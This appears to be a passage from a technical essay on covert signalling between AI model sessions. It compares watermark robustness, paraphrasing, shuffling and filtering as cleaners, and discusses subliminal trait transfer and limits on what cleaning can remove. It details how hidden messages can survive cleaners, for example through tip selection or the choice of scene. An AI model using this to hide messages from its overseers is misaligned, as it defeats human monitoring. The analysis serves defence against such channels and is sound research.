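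Newer watermarks survive regeneration much better. *BiSLW* (2026) hides its signal in both broad and fine patterns of the representation a diffusion model works on. Its decoder recovered more than 96 percent of the bits after moderate regeneration and 92 percent after strong regeneration. If the errors are random, 92 percent accuracy leaves a capacity of about 0.6 bits per bit sent.

Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping*, recovered a complete 32-bit message from 94.6 percent of pictures after an advanced regeneration attack. Their method can mark any existing picture:

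1. It runs a diffusion model backwards to find the 16,384 numbers from which the model would generate the picture.
2. It turns the message into 63 bits with an error-correcting code and repeats each bit five times.
3. It writes these bits into the signs of about 2 percent of the numbers, at positions known only to someone with the key, and makes those numbers unusually large.
4. It regenerates the picture and adjusts the remaining numbers repeatedly until the result looks like the original.

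The signal survives cleaning because it affects how the diffusion model composes the picture, and a cleaner built on a similar model tends to preserve that composition. The signal carries only 32 bits, compared with the 14,900 that light noise would leave, but 32 bits can distinguish more than four billion messages. The sender needs a diffusion model, a secret key and many rounds of adjustment, which an ordinary call doesn't provide.

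Hidden signals that withstand ordinary handling are already in wide use. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has put an invisible watermark, built to survive common changes to images, on more than ten billion images and video frames. The watermark isn't a covert channel, because its purpose is public.

A developer could also overwrite any hidden signal with a random message. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev et al., 2026) tested 32 watermarks against 34 removal methods, and separately tried to overwrite each mark with another. Some marks that withstood ordinary distortions were highly vulnerable to overwriting. A developer who doesn't know where a signal is might therefore overwrite the picture with several different watermarks, although each would degrade it a little more.

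The harm done by removing a watermark depends on how closely the cleaned picture must match the original. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) argues that strong diffusion is a poor tool when fidelity matters, because it also changes details unrelated to the watermark. Those changes may be acceptable in an illustration, but not in a medical scan or a photograph of a circuit board.

Accidental codes such as CycleGAN's texture are much more fragile than these watermarks, because nothing in training required them to survive cleaning. Cleaning is therefore most likely to work when the sender developed its signal without the cleaner in place.

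### Paraphrasing and shuffling

A cleaner has to rewrite text, because text has no pixel values to blur. An ideal paraphraser would turn all texts with the same meaning into the same output. It would reduce the 33.5 million versions of the 25-sentence notes file to one, erasing the 25 bits in the choice of phrasing.

A real paraphraser partly follows the wording it receives. If it keeps the sender's choice in 80 percent of sentences and reverses it in the rest, the file can still carry 25 × [1 − H(0.2)], or about 7 bits. If each choice in the output is unrelated to the original, this route carries no information. Some notes also have to stay exact, because rewording a build command or a file name would break it.

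Sorting or shuffling a list removes only the information in the order of its items. Ten different numbers below 1,000 can carry almost 100 bits if their order counts. They can appear in 3.6 million orders, so removing the order removes about 22 bits. The other 78 bits are in the choice of numbers. Sorting does no harm to an ordinary list of tips, but it would make a list of build steps unusable.

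Experiments on subliminal learning give mixed results for shuffling the numbers and for paraphrasing the data. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that either one destroys the signal. But Tang and colleagues used artificial lists in which the order meant nothing, and these kept up to 92 percent of the transfer in some models, so shuffling won't always work.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students still acquired the trait from paraphrased data in many configurations. The researchers paraphrased the prompts, so the teacher's replies may have kept their signal. Liminal training, which changes how the student learns instead of cleaning the data, worked better. Freezing some of the student's layers helped only partly, and the student learned less of its intended task as more layers were frozen.

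It also matters which model does the rewriting. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love an animal and had it paraphrase text on unrelated subjects. Training on these paraphrases raised a student model's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference passed to the student even when the text said the writer disliked the animal. Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with a preference for tigers, using a Llama model and stricter filters, and traced the effect to a single steering vector.

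A paraphraser can add one hidden signal while removing another. If the developer uses a copy of the sender to clean the sender's text, the copy may put back the same habits of wording. A paraphraser from a different model family is less likely to put them back, and its own habits are less likely to influence the receiver. However, traits sometimes pass between families through prose.

Filtering out suspicious examples is weaker than rewriting, because it leaves the remaining examples unchanged. Cloud and colleagues warn that filtering may be insufficient even in principle, because the signal appears to lie in subtle statistical patterns rather than in the text's meaning.

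Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that patterns above the level of wording in written reasoning, such as whether a step mentions a way the approach could fail, can survive paraphrasing. However, a paraphraser that was told which pattern to remove cut the share of messages decoded correctly by 58 to 72 percentage points.

### What a faithful cleaner has to keep

A cleaner is useful only if it preserves the content that the next call needs. This sets a limit on what any cleaner can remove. Let M be the message, X the carrier, f(X) the cleaned carrier and u(X) the useful content. If cleaning leaves the useful content unchanged, a receiver can work it out from f(X), and so

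I(M; f(X)) ≥ I(M; u(X))

Cleaning therefore preserves any information about the message that the useful content carries. Suppose a model knows 20 equally helpful tips about a project and has room to save ten. It can choose them in 184,756 ways, so the selection can carry up to 17 bits. A paraphraser may reword all ten tips, and a sorter may alphabetize them, but a faithful cleaner has to keep the same ten. Similarly, a model that generates an illustration can choose the background, camera angle and objects on the table, and a cleaner that preserves the scene preserves those choices.

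Liu and Wei found a version of this limit inside diffusion models. In a simplified model where pictures follow a bell curve, each cleaning step multiplies a small change by

1 − h/σ²

Here h is the size of the step and σ² is how much natural pictures vary in the direction of the change. Suppose h is 0.008. If natural pictures hardly vary in that direction, with a σ² of 0.01, the change shrinks to 20 percent of its original size after one step and to less than 1 percent after three. If they vary a lot, with a σ² of 1, about 98 percent of the change remains after three steps. Measurements on a real diffusion model showed the same pattern. The cleaner suppresses changes that make a picture look unnatural and largely keeps those that turn it into another plausible picture.

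This is also why Zhao and colleagues had little success against watermarks that change what a picture shows but keep its meaning similar. A person who compared the marked picture with the original might notice that an object had a different shape, but someone who saw only the marked picture would have no reason to suspect a message.

A developer can reduce this remaining capacity by taking choices away from the sender. Software could save a random half of the tips that a model proposes, or require every note to use the same fields. Random selection would sometimes discard a tip that the next session needs, and fixed fields would leave no place for unforeseen problems.
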